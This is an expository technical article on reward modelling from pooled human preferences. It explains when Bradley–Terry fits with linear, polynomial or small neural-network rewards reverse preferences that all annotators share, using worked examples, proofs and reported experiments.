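Normalising can even cause reversals. Suppose the differences form a Gaussian cloud that is 1 + η times as wide as it is tall. Rescaling one feature makes the cloud round, so lengths no longer depend on direction. The theorem's argument then applies, and a fit to the raw differences respects every unanimous preference. If developers instead divide each raw difference by its length, the same feature rescaling turns the data into exactly the ellipse example. To avoid this, they would need to make the cloud round before normalising.

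### How even are real directions?

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest detecting uneven directions with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. If the directions were uniform and the lengths equal, the variance would be the same in every direction.

Real embeddings appear far from evenly spread across directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that random internal representations in 21 language models had average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers studied, where 1 means the same direction. These figures overstate the problem for reward models, because subtracting one response's embedding from another's removes whatever all embeddings share. But *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes concentration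 along a few dominant directions, which subtraction need not remove.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. They applied principal component analysis to the differences between chosen and rejected responses in 550,000 pairs and used each component as a separate reward model. With 2,048 features, combining more than about 100 components brought no further improvement on new preferences. This measures how useful the components are, not how much the differences vary along them, but it would be surprising if the differences varied equally in every direction.

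Reweighting can even out directions that are rare, but if a direction is missing, developers would have to collect new comparisons, and there may be no pair of sensible answers that differ in that direction. Nasipuri and colleagues object that the remedy requires control over how comparisons are sampled, and they take the comparisons as given.

A dataset can pass the variance check and still produce a reversal. Suppose annotators compare only pairs that differ by (1, 0) or by (0, 1), equally often, so the lengths are equal and the variance is balanced. Let 60% of annotators have weights (3, −1) and 40% have (−1, 2). The first difference wins 60% of the votes and the second 40%, so the fitted weights are ln 1.5 and −ln 1.5, or about (0.41, −0.41). Then take two new responses whose difference, first minus second, is (1, 1.5). The groups score this difference at 1.5 and 2, so everyone prefers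 the first response, but the model scores it at about −0.20 and ranks the second higher.

More directions would narrow the gaps, but Hollender and Kraiczy give no bound on how many comparisons are enough, and they name such bounds as a next step. With few annotators, a random sample cannot guarantee that the fitted weights respect every unanimous direction, because weights that do so must be a mixture of the annotators' weights. With three principles and 2,048 features, these mixtures lie in a three-dimensional subspace, and sampling error will almost always move the fitted weights outside it.

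A workable bound would have to allow for small errors. If the fitted weights are a mixture plus an error of length e, the model can reverse a unanimous direction of length one only if the mixture scores it at e or less. A small error can therefore reverse only pairs that the mixture scores almost equally.

Most research on choosing comparisons efficiently has had a different aim. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels needed to train a linear last layer on a frozen network, but it assumes a single true reward. The most informative comparisons for a Bradley–Terry model can depend strongly on its weights, which are unknown at the start (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026). If a language model is the judge, changing the mix of comparisons can also expose judging errors that had previously balanced out (*Optimal Design for Active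 Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, 2026).

### Uniform in which units?

Whether the directions are uniform depends on the units of the features, so even a developer who could make them uniform would have to choose the units. Suppose one feature measures helpfulness and another measures harmlessness, and half the annotators care only about the first and half only about the second. With uniform directions, symmetry gives the two features equal weights. If the developer doubles every helpfulness score and makes the directions uniform in the new units, the new weights are also equal, so helpfulness counts twice as much in the old units. Both fits agree with every unanimous preference, but they rank some pairs differently where the annotators disagree.

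The method in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) requires a related choice. It reweights responses so that near-duplicates don't distort an unrestricted reward. Each response's weight is the share of a region of feature space that lies closer to it than to any other response, and the developer has to pick the region. If the region is a square with responses at three of its corners, the two at opposite corners get 0.375 each and the one between them gets 0.25. In an experiment with descriptions of Paris, Procaccia and colleagues used a unit cube and found similar results with other regions, but their method doesn't determine which region is right.

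Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether feature space has a natural measure against which to rebalance data. They also ask when rebalancing is justified, since frequent comparisons may be the ones that matter most in the application. Weighting rare and common directions equally protects unanimous preferences everywhere, but the model may then fit everyday disagreements less well.

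## Polynomial and neural-network rewards: more features do not remove the problem

Adding squared length as a feature repaired the ranking in the earlier example of a taste for medium length, but a more flexible reward does not guarantee that reversals will be avoided in general. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. In each case, they construct data from linear annotators for which the best-fitting reward reverses a unanimous preference.

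### A polynomial is a linear reward with more features

With two features x and y, a reward of degree two has the form

r = θ₁x + θ₂y + θ₃x² + θ₄xy + θ₅y².

A quadratic reward in x and y is curved in those variables but linear in its weights, so it is a linear reward over the five features x, y, x², xy and y². Adding a constant term has no effect because it cancels when Bradley–Terry compares two rewards. A polynomial of degree k in x and y has k(k+3)/2 features, excluding the constant, which gives 2, 5 and 9 features for degrees 1, 2 and 3.

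The results for linear rewards therefore also hold for the longer list of features. For degree two, the win surpluses must satisfy five equations instead of two, and a reversal in general position needs at least seven responses, two more than the number of features.

The annotators' rankings still depend only on x and y. A polynomial that gives zero weight to the squares and the product can match every preference they all share, so any reversal is avoidable.

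Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for every polynomial degree k, a reversal can occur with two original features, three annotators and k(k+1) + 2 responses, which is 4, 8 and 14 responses for degrees one, two and three. The theorem covers the same losses as the four-response case, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Responses on parallel lines

The proof follows the same plan as the four-response case, which is the degree-one case. The new step is to place the responses so that only one polynomial can produce the best rewards.

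For polynomials of degree two, seven responses are enough to produce the reversal. Two annotators care only about helpfulness and rank the responses g, f, e, d, c, a, b from best to worst. The third cares only about harmlessness and ranks them a, b, c, d, e, f, g. With a and b both at reward 0, the best rewards for c, d, e, f and g are about 0.306, 0.504, 0.703, 0.905 and 1.115.

Each response has two coordinates, u and v, where u is the reward just computed and v is the number of the line the response lies on. Its helpfulness is u + v and its harmlessness is −2u − v. This change of variables is linear and invertible, so a degree-two polynomial in the features is also a degree-two polynomial in u and v.

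| Response | u | v | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.306 | 1 | 1.306 | −1.612 |
| d | 0.504 | 1 | 1.504 | −2.008 |
| e | 0.703 | 1 | 1.703 | −2.406 |
| f | 0.905 | 2 | 2.905 | −3.810 |
| g | 1.115 | 2 | 3.115 | −4.230 |

The reward r = u fits perfectly, in the sense that it gives every response its best value. To see that no other quadratic does, write r = αu + βv + γu² + κuv + λv² and go along the lines:

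- On the line v = 1, the reward is γu² + (α + κ)u + (β + λ). It has to equal u at three points, and a quadratic in one variable that does so equals u everywhere. Hence γ = 0, α + κ = 1 and β + λ = 0.
- On the line v = 2, the reward is now (α + 2κ)u + (2β + 4λ). It has to equal u at two points, so α + 2κ = 1 and 2β + 4λ = 0.

Together these equations give α = 1 and set the other four weights to zero. The best quadratic is u, which equals minus the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. Even with the squares and the product available, the best fit penalises both qualities that the annotators want.

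As with four responses, making a better than b by a small amount δ on both features separates the two. The polynomial's linear terms then contribute −2δ to a's reward, while the squared terms contribute only multiples of δ². These shrink faster than 2δ, so for small enough δ the fitted polynomial still ranks b above a.

A first-order estimate like the one for four responses gives a reward of about −2δ + 373δ² for a. The reversal then lasts until δ reaches roughly 0.005, compared with 0.0134 in the degree-one example. At δ = 0.002, a scores about 0.0025 below b.

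The same argument works for higher degrees. Let p be a polynomial of degree k that gives every response its best reward. If the first line holds k + 1 responses, p − u is zero at k + 1 points on that line and therefore on the whole line, so v − 1 is a factor of p − u. Dividing by this factor leaves a polynomial of degree k − 1, and the same step applies to it on the next line. After k lines, p − u is a constant times (v − 1)(v − 2)…(v − k). At b, where v = 0, p − u is zero but this product isn't, so the constant must be zero.

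Hollender and Kraiczy put k + 1 responses on every line. The degree falls by one at each step, so it is enough to put k + 1 on the first line, k on the second, and so on down to 2 on the last. Including a and b, this makes 4, 7 and 11 responses for degrees one, two and three. In each case the total is two more than the number of features, so no example in general position can be smaller.

### Networks with one hidden layer

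A neural network can adjust its features during training as well as their weights. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the simplest kind, with one hidden layer of w units:

r(x, y) = β + sum over i of αᵢ max(0, pᵢx + qᵢy + sᵢ).

Each unit is zero on one side of a line and rises steadily on the other. The reward is therefore a surface made of flat pieces, folded along at most w lines. With enough units such a network can approximate any continuous reward, so the result depends on fixing the width.

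They prove that for every width of at least two there is a reversal with two features and three annotators, provided that the network's parameters must stay below some finite bound. The number of responses is

3w × (1 + w + w(w − 1)/2) + 3,

which is 27 for width two, 66 for width three and about 1.5 million for width 100. It grows like the cube of the width. The proof doesn't try to minimise this number, so smaller examples may exist.

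The construction starts from a target reward that depends only on x + y. The target rises as x + y falls below zero, with slope 1 in the first strip of the plane, M in the second, M² in the third, and so on for w strips. Each strip contains many responses, no three on a line. The features are chosen so that the target gives every response its best reward.

Any other network that fits equally well must have the same shape near a and b, for the following reasons:

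- Its folds cut the plane into at most 1 + w + w(w − 1)/2 regions. Each strip holds three times that many responses, so at least three of them share a region.
- Three points that are not on a line determine a flat piece, so the network has the target's slope somewhere in every strip.
- It has only w units with which to produce w different slopes. For all but finitely many values of M, it can do so only if all its folds run parallel to the strips.
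- At least w − 1 folds must lie between the strips. One more response, at the edge of the first strip, leaves the last fold no room to change the reward near a and b.

So near b, every best network's reward falls as either feature rises. If a is placed at b + (δ, 2δ), it is better than b on both features, but its reward is about 3δ lower.

The bound on the parameters ensures that a best network exists and that Berge's theorem applies. Any larger finite bound also works, although δ may have to be smaller. A more serious limitation is that the result covers only networks that minimize the loss. Because the loss is no longer convex, gradient descent may end at a different network, which might or might not reverse the pair.

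Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on frozen features, and to transformers of a fixed architecture, again with bounded parameters. Both extensions are unproven but would matter in practice. For example, the baseline reward models in *AdaJudge* (2026) use a multilayer network instead of a single linear layer on top of a language model's hidden state, and their training also adjusted the language model.

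### Whether the features or the responses come first

These theorems fix the kind of reward first and then choose the responses. In the opposite order, the conclusion is reversed. Take any m responses with different features. A polynomial of degree m − 1 can give them any rewards at all, because for each response one can multiply m − 1 linear factors, each equal to zero at one of the other responses but not at this one. With complete comparisons, the fit is then the same as for an unrestricted reward, which never reverses a unanimous preference. So two statements hold together:

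- for every set of responses, some degree is high enough to prevent a reversal;
- for every degree, some set of responses produces one.

Nasipuri and colleagues say the result shows that a larger class of rewards does not help. That is right if the aim is a guarantee for all data, but a larger class can help with a particular data set. In the seven-response example, cubic terms are enough because they bring the number of features to nine.

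However, this repair can make the reward very steep. The unrestricted fit to those seven responses places a's reward about 0.6 above b's. At δ = 0.002, a cubic must therefore rise by about 0.6 when each feature increases by 0.002, even though the rewards of all seven responses span only about 1.4. The guarantee covers only the seven responses in the data, and a reward that steep could easily score an eighth response wrongly.

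### Features and comparisons in current reward models

Suppose each prompt has only two responses. If the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent, a linear reward can set the difference in reward for each pair separately, so no reversal among those pairs is possible. Linear independence requires at least as many features as pairs.

Some recent models have that many. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 49,152 features from several layers of a frozen language model, Qwen3-8B, which they had already adapted to preference data. They then fitted five linear scores, for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, to two AI models' ratings of 18,800 responses in 9,400 pairs. Because they fitted the scores to ratings, the Bradley–Terry results don't apply directly, but a Bradley–Terry reward over the same features would have more than five features per pair.

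Even so, having more features than data removes reversals only if the weights are free to use the extra features. Wang and colleagues started from zero weights, applied weight decay and stopped training when the error on held-out responses no longer fell. These precautions are sensible with so many features, but similar limits on the weights produced the reversal in the case with one annotator, three responses and two features.

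The usual last layer is much smaller. Wang and colleagues adapted the same language model by training it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 95,017 pairs. Its hidden state has 4,096 entries, so there were about 23 pairs per feature. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight Bradley–Terry reward models on 26 million pairs. The one built on Qwen3-8B had more than 6,000 pairs per feature.

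A last layer with so many pairs per feature can't set every lead separately if the features stay frozen. That makes reversals possible without making them likely, because they occur only if the disagreements also push the weights in a bad direction. In both cases, training adjusted the language model along with its last layer, so the frozen-feature count understates how flexible the models were. Nasipuri and colleagues found that a linear reward reversed fewer unanimous preferences when it had more features.

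### Do richer features make disagreement harder to fit?

A different argument against adding features comes from Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They let the reward be any function of the features and measure its excess loss, the amount by which it exceeds the loss of a model that predicts every share of annotators exactly. They split this excess into two parts:

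- The embedding loss comes from responses that the features fail to distinguish. The model has to treat them alike, whatever people think of them.
- The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can match, even after averaging over the responses that look alike.

Adding features separates more responses, which lowers the embedding loss. But it also exposes more conflicts among the pooled preferences, so a lower bound on the agreement cost rises.

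In the smallest example, the alternatives have feature vectors c = (1, 0), d = (0, 1) and e = (1, 1). Two thirds of people prefer c to d, two thirds prefer d to e, and two thirds prefer e to c. A model that uses only the first feature must give c and e the same score, because that feature is 1 for both. A model that uses both features can give all three different scores, but no set of scores can match all three majority preferences, because they form a cycle.

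But the total excess loss is the same in both cases. The best reward scores all three responses equally, and the excess is about 0.057 on each pair. The second feature only moves this amount from one part of the sum to the other.

More generally, if a longer list of features retains everything in a shorter one, a reward over the longer list can copy the best reward over the shorter one, so adding features can't raise the lowest attainable loss. But Dong and colleagues report that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, in tests on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. When the lists are nested, the rise beyond that number must have another cause, such as gradient descent stopping short of the optimum.

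A high agreement cost also does not imply a reversal. In the seven-response example, two thirds of the annotators prefer d to c, e to d and e to c. Matching the first two shares requires d to lead c by ln 2 and e to lead d by ln 2, which puts e ahead of c by 2 ln 2, but matching the third share requires e to lead c by only ln 2. Even an unrestricted reward can't avoid this cost, but it respects every unanimous preference.

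When the reward can be any function of the features, features that better distinguish responses help preserve unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone prefers a to b. A coarse embedding can give a the same features as a much worse response, so the two must share a reward, which can fall below b's. Once every response has distinct features, each can receive any reward, and with complete comparisons no unanimous preference is reversed.

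## How third responses and correlated features turn the weights

The six-response example has fifteen pairs. The annotators all prefer a to b, but they split eleven to four on each of the other fourteen pairs. The model fits one set of weights to all fifteen pairs, and the fourteen disputed pairs largely determine those weights.

### The pull of one comparison

By the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss, each comparison pulls the weights by

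(observed share − predicted share) × (difference in features),

and the fit is the point where all the pulls cancel. The first factor measures how wrong the model is and can never exceed 1. For a unanimous pair that the model scores equally, it is one half. The second factor has no upper limit, and it shrinks towards zero as the two responses get closer, so a close pair pulls weakly even when everyone agrees on it.

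Xie and colleagues split the training update of real reward models into the same two factors. The formula is exact for the last linear layer, and they derive an upper bound for the network underneath that also grows with the distance between the responses. Among pairs on which a model was about equally wrong, the updates still grew with this distance. The researchers also tested two losses that account for how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, but neither consistently beat the plain loss, and the effect of distance remains in both.

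In the six-response example with ε = 0.05, response b is at (0, 0), a at (−0.05, 0.1) and c at (2, 1). When all weights are zero, the disputed comparison of c with b pulls more than nine times as hard as the unanimous comparison of a with b, because the feature difference is twenty times as long. At (0.55, 0.27), the best-fitting weights for which a and b tie, the comparison of a with b pulls by (−0.025, 0.05), which would raise a's score. The other fourteen comparisons together pull twice as hard in the opposite direction, by about (0.05, −0.10), so the weights move past the tie and b scores higher than a. Doubling ε roughly doubles the pull of the unanimous pair, which is why the reversal ends near ε = 0.097.

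Weighting each pair by the inverse of its distance, as NormBT does, would fix this example. The unanimous pair then keeps a pull of one half however small ε is, and the fitted weights are about (0.49, 0.92), which rank a above b. But the same method can make a reversal worse, as the ellipse example showed.

### Votes ignore distance, predictions cannot

Short differences do more harm when the long ones fail to pull the weights in a sensible direction, which can happen because votes and predictions change with distance in different ways.

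A linear annotator votes for whichever response she scores higher, however small the difference. In the core of the six-response example, 11/15 of annotators therefore vote for c over d, for d over b and for c over b. The model cannot predict 11/15 for all three pairs, because that would require a score difference of ln(11/4) ≈ 1.01 in each, and the difference between c and b is always the sum of the other two. The best fit predicts 2/3 for c over d and for d over b, which is too low, and 4/5 for c over b, which is too high.

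The fitted weights are the ones that keep this misfit small, whatever they imply about a and b. The majority's own weights, (1, 1), fit the votes badly. They give c a score of 3, d a score of 2 and b a score of 0, so d is much closer to c than to b. Even when scaled to fit the votes as well as possible, they predict 61% for c over d and 71% for d over b, although the votes on the two pairs were identical. Dropping the second feature spaces the three responses evenly and fits the votes better. The eleven annotators care about that feature as much as the first, but their rankings don't show how much they prefer one response to another.

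Votes that did carry this information would change the result. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume noisy annotators, each of whom picks a response with the Bradley–Terry probability given by her own weights. Suppose the eleven and the four vote this way, with their weights (1, 1) and (−1, 0) multiplied by a precision β, and let ε be very small. At β = 1 the fitted weights are about (0.33, 0.48), and a scores above b. The reversal appears only when β exceeds about 2.3, where an annotator picks the better of two responses one point apart before scaling 91% of the time. For very small β, the fit approaches β times the average of all fifteen weight vectors, which respects every unanimous preference. In this example the reversal depends on annotators being consistent, and more careful annotators would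 make it worse.

### What correlation does to a weight

Across c = (2, 1), d = (1, 1) and b = (0, 0), the two features have a correlation of 0.87, and each predicts winning if used alone. With only the second feature, c and d get equal rewards, both higher than b's, and the fitted weight is ln(11/4) ≈ 1.01. When the first feature is added, the weight on the second drops to zero, because the best-fitting rewards for c, d and b are 2 ln 2, ln 2 and 0, exactly proportional to the first feature. The same effect occurs in ordinary regression, where a predictor's coefficient can fall to zero when a correlated predictor is added.

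When two features mostly rise and fall together, a few responses determine how the model divides the credit between them. Here it is d alone. Move d to (x, 1), with x between 0 and 2. Every annotator's ranking stays the same, so the votes and the best rewards do too, and d must still score halfway between b and c. The weights have to change to keep it there:

θ₁ = ln 2 / (2 − x), θ₂ = 2 ln 2 × (1 − x) / (2 − x).

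| First feature of d | Correlation of the features | Fitted weights | Reward of a, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | (0.46, 0.46) | +0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | (0.55, 0.28) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.87 | (0.69, 0) | −0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | (1.39, −1.39) | −4.16 |

The last column holds for very small ε, with b at zero. In the top row, the fit recovers the majority's direction exactly. In the bottom row, it penalises the second feature as heavily as it rewards the first, although eleven annotators like the second feature and the other four are indifferent to it. The votes, a and b are the same in both rows, so the position of the third response determines whether the model ranks a and b correctly.

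Removing the correlation would not remove the reversal. If we subtract half the first feature from the second, the new feature is uncorrelated with the first over the three core responses. But a linear reward can still produce the same scores as before, so the fit still places b above a. The reversal depends on where the fitted weights lie relative to the annotators' weights. Because correlation depends on the choice of features, we need a test that gives the same answer in any coordinates.

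### A test that covers every possible pair

Let the annotators have weights v₁, …, v_n, and suppose that they share at least one strictly preferred direction: some z₀ with vᵢ·z₀ > 0 for all of them. The fitted weights θ then respect every possible unanimous preference, including those on pairs nobody has compared, exactly when

θ = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_n v_n, with no λ negative and θ not zero.

The set of all such combinations is a cone, which with two annotators in a plane is the wedge between their weight vectors.

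If θ is such a combination and every annotator prefers direction z, then θ·z is a sum of terms λᵢ(vᵢ·z), none negative and at least one positive. So θ·z > 0, which proves one half of the result.

The other half uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If θ lies outside the cone, the lemma gives a direction z with vᵢ·z ≥ 0 for every annotator and θ·z < 0. To find it, let q be the point of the cone nearest to θ, and take z = q − θ. Adding a positive multiple of any vᵢ to q gives another point of the cone, which cannot be closer to θ, so vᵢ·z ≥ 0. Scaling q by a positive factor also gives a point of the cone that is no closer to θ, so q·z = 0. Hence θ·z = q·z − z·z = −z·z, which is negative.

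Some annotators may be indifferent to this z, and a unanimous preference must be strict, so we replace z with z + ηz₀ for a small η > 0. If η is small enough, every annotator strictly prefers the new vector, and its score under θ is still negative. Weights of zero also fail, because they tie every pair. This completes the proof.

The shared direction is a necessary assumption. Two annotators with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have no unanimous preferences, so no θ can violate one. This includes θ = (0, 1), which is not a combination of their weights.

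The core weights (ln 2, 0) fail the test. A combination of the two groups' weights has the form λ(1, 1) + μ(−1, 0) = (λ − μ, λ), so matching the core weights requires λ = 0 and μ = −ln 2. The core weights are therefore a negative multiple of the minority's weights, with no contribution from the majority's. A model with these weights ranks every pair opposite to the minority, so it reverses every preference that the two groups share. In the smaller example with rounder numbers, the fitted weights (0.584, 0.819) have a coefficient of about 0.05 on the weights (10, 11) of the two annotators and about −0.09 on the weights (−1, −3) of the third. In both examples, the outvoted side gets a negative coefficient, which is worse for it than a coefficient of zero.

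A model can show no reversals on its training data and still fail this test. With ε slightly above 0.097, the six-response fit ranks a above b, so the data contain no reversal. The weights are still close to (0.55, 0.28), which is outside the cone because any combination of the two groups' weights has a second coordinate at least as large as the first. If two new responses differ by (−1, 1.5), the eleven score the difference at 0.5 and the four score it at 1, so everyone prefers the first response. The model scores the difference at about −0.13 and ranks the second response higher.

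### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists know the cone from a result about social welfare. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) shows that if people and their society both rank lotteries by expected utility, and society respects the preferences its members share, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. A lottery is a list of probabilities, and its expected utility is the sum of each probability times the utility of that outcome. Expected utility is therefore a linear reward with probabilities as features and utilities as weights.

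Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) distinguish two conditions in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. If society need only be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, and the weights may have any sign. If it must also weakly prefer whatever everyone weakly prefers, the weights cannot be negative. The core weights (ln 2, 0) meet the first condition but fail the second. They meet the first trivially because the two groups' weight vectors span the plane, so any θ is a combination of them. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses Farkas' lemma to show that under a stricter condition, where society must follow one of two members whenever the other has no objection, both members get strictly positive weights.

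The theorem needs a rich set of options. The general version proved in *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) assumes a convex range, meaning that any mixture of attainable utility levels is also attainable. Lotteries provide such mixtures, but a finite set of responses does not. The fit with ε just above 0.097 can therefore respect every unanimous preference in its data even though its weights are not a nonnegative combination of people's weights.

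*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition still leave society's utility close to a weighted sum. For linear rewards, the nearest-point argument shows that the distance from θ to the cone is exactly the largest amount by which θ can score a direction of length one below zero when no annotator objects to that direction. For (ln 2, 0), the distance is ln 2/√2 ≈ 0.49. The gap between a and b was tiny only because the two responses were so close together.

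Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify a weighted sum of annotators' utilities as the target, and they show what the pooled fit achieves instead. The pulls add up to zero, so they still do when multiplied by any one annotator's weights. If the model chooses between responses with its predicted probabilities, on pairs like those in training, each annotator is therefore exactly as well off in total, by her own weights, as if a randomly drawn annotator had decided every pair.

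This guarantee concerns totals, so a reversal can still occur. A random annotator would always pick a over b, while the model picks a slightly less than half the time, and other pairs offset the difference in the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues also call the fit "unanimous" when votes contain no noise, but they mean a weaker property that applies only when all annotators have identical preferences.

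### Reversing a pair that is far apart

The argument needs the unanimous comparisons to have little influence on the weights. In the six-response example, they have little influence because a and b are nearly identical, so a sceptic could reply that their order hardly matters. But unanimous comparisons can also have little influence because they are rare, even if the two responses differ clearly.

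Suppose there are N near-copies of a response at each of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), in groups called c, d and b, and a single response a = (−1, 2), which is as far from b as c is. The same eleven annotators as before score c, d, a and b at 3, 2, 1 and 0. The same four score a at 1, b at 0, d at −1 and c at −2. All fifteen prefer a to every copy of b.

With complete comparisons, each pair of groups contributes N² comparisons, and a meets each group N times. Comparisons within a group add almost nothing if the copies are close enough together. Dividing by N, the optimum satisfies

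N × (pull of the core) + (pull of a's comparisons with b, c and d) = 0.

As N grows, the core dominates, the weights approach (ln 2, 0), and the reward of a approaches −ln 2 ≈ −0.69, with b at zero. To see how quickly, start from the core weights. The model gives a one chance in three against b, so that comparison pulls by 2/3 × (−1, 2). It gives c eight chances in nine against a and d four in five, where the votes say 11/15, which adds −7/45 × (3, −1) and −1/15 × (2, −1). The total is about (−1.27, 1.56). Dividing by N times the core's curvature, the matrix with rows (244, 122) and (122, 86) divided by 225, moves the weights by about (−11.0, 19.7)/N. The reward of a is therefore about −0.693 + 50.4/N for large N. Solving the equation numerically gives these values:

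| Copies of each core response | Fitted weights | Reward of a (b = 0) | Predicted chance that b beats a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.56, 0.89) | +1.23 | 23% |
| 10 | (0.45, 0.50) | +0.55 | 36% |
| 100 | (0.61, 0.15) | −0.30 | 57% |
| 1,000 | (0.68, 0.02) | −0.64 | 66% |
| no limit | (0.69, 0) | −0.69 | 67% |

The order flips at about 44 copies. With 1,000 copies, the model reverses 1,000 unanimous preferences, all between responses that are far apart. Response a wins the equivalent of 1,533 of its 3,000 comparisons, but the model predicts about 667 wins. This large error barely affects the loss because there are three million comparisons between the three groups.

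Four responses, rather than thousands, give the same fit if each pair among b, c and d has N times as many labels as each pair that includes a, and the vote shares stay the same. A developer could get such data if answers like a are rare. An unrestricted reward fitted to the same labels would still rank a above b, so the uneven counts cause the reversal only when combined with the shared weights.

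Procaccia and colleagues studied how near-duplicates affect rewards that are unrestricted except for a penalty on large scores. They call a method robust if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes every reward arbitrarily little, and they prove that the standard fit is not robust. In their experiment, language models generated descriptions of Paris and stood in for annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward, but descriptions about art came first after near-duplicates were added. Procaccia and colleagues note that the experiment does not show how common near-duplicates are in practice. They see reason for concern because people who write prompts often choose their own topics, and because answers from the same language model can look alike.

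If the reward is unrestricted, duplicates can change which side wins where annotators disagree, but they cannot reverse a unanimous preference when the comparisons are complete.

The reweighting that Procaccia and colleagues propose works on the example with N copies. If each of the three groups has the same total weight as a, the linear fit matches the first row of the table, where a scores 1.23 higher than b. The reweighting doesn't help in the six-response example if all six responses get the same weight, because equal weights don't change the shape of the loss, so b still scores above a.

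## Reversals measured on real rankings, and linear rules that avoid them

The constructed examples show that reversals can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri and colleagues counted them on rankings from real people, and compared Bradley–Terry fitting with two linear programs designed to respect unanimous and majority preferences.

### Five people, four statements, 500 topics

The rankings come from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which a language model writes statements meant to help a group find common ground. The data contain 2,710 elections, each with five people ranking four statements on one topic. For each trial, Nasipuri and colleagues drew 500 topics at random, for a total of 2,000 statements, and used an embedding model to turn each statement into 768 features. They compared statements only within a topic, so a trial has at most 3,000 pairs.

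The linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs, while the two programs reversed 0.65% and 0.44%. Nasipuri and colleagues do not report how many pairs were unanimous, but their other figures imply it. The Bradley–Terry reward reversed 22.71% of the pairs with a non-unanimous majority and 17.51% of all pairs. If u is the unanimous share, then 2.24u + 22.71(1 − u) = 17.51, so u is about a quarter, or roughly 760 pairs per trial. The Bradley–Terry reward reversed about 17 of these, and the two programs reversed about five and three.

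The 17 reversals were very probably avoidable, although Nasipuri and colleagues do not separate avoidable reversals from unavoidable ones. An unrestricted reward would have reversed none of the unanimous pairs, because the comparisons within each topic are complete. A linear reward could almost certainly have respected them all too. With 768 features in general position, it can set 768 independent differences in reward to any values. The roughly 760 unanimous pairs need fewer than that, since some follow from others. For example, a reward that ranks a above c and c above b must also rank a above b.

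### With fewer features, the order changes

Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the experiment after compressing the features with principal component analysis. The table gives the percentage of unanimous pairs that each method reversed on 500 topics. The next part explains the two linear programs, the least-slack program and the penalty program.

| Features | Bradley–Terry | Least-slack program | Penalty program |
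|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34 | 10.90 | 9.26 |
| 200 | 6.70 | 9.93 | 8.44 |
| 250 | 6.29 | 9.51 | 8.04 |
| 500 | 3.34 | 6.74 | 5.07 |
| 768 | 2.24 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Bradley–Terry fitting reversed fewer unanimous pairs than both programs in every row except the last. The programs still reversed fewer pairs in total because they reversed fewer majority preferences. The headline comparison is therefore much less general than it looks.

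The likely reason is that the methods treat the size of a majority differently. When all weights are zero, a pair that five people decide unanimously pulls the Bradley–Terry weights with a residual of 0.5, while a 3–2 pair has a residual of only 0.1. The programs count the two pairs equally, so if the features cannot satisfy every majority, the programs will violate a unanimous preference to satisfy two narrow ones. With 768 features, far fewer majorities have to be violated.

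That last row also needs care, because Nasipuri and colleagues count reversals on the same rankings they used to fit the reward. Four statements on each of 500 topics give 1,500 independent reward differences, and 768 weights are enough to memorise many of them. The experiment doesn't test a fitted reward on new topics, where a developer would use it.

The Bradley–Terry fit restricted each weight to between −1 and 1 and the optimiser to at most 100 steps. Either limit can cause a reversal even with a single annotator, as an earlier section showed, so a fit without them might give a rate other than 2.24%. The limit on weights matters less to the programs, which require only that a preferred response score 0.00001 higher.

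The people who ranked the statements also may not be linear annotators. With 768 features this hardly affects whether a suitable reward exists, but with 150 features there may be some unanimous preferences that no linear reward can match.

Nasipuri and colleagues also ran simulations in which they drew the features from a normal distribution, ranked the responses by a random linear reward, and gave each annotator a noisy copy of that ranking. With 11 annotators, 50 responses and 25 features, the penalty program reversed the fewest unanimous pairs, and its advantage over the Bradley–Terry fit grew with the noise. The runs with less noise are better evidence, however, because at the highest noise level the annotators rank at random. Eleven random rankings agree on a given pair only once in 1,024 times, so each run has about one unanimous pair among its 1,225, and the agreement on it is a coincidence.

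### Other measurements

A second count of this kind would need preference data that keep each annotator's labels, which *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes are scarce. In PRISM, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people judge the same pair. MultiPref is more promising because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. Fitting a linear reward to those labels would show how often reversals occur on chatbot answers.

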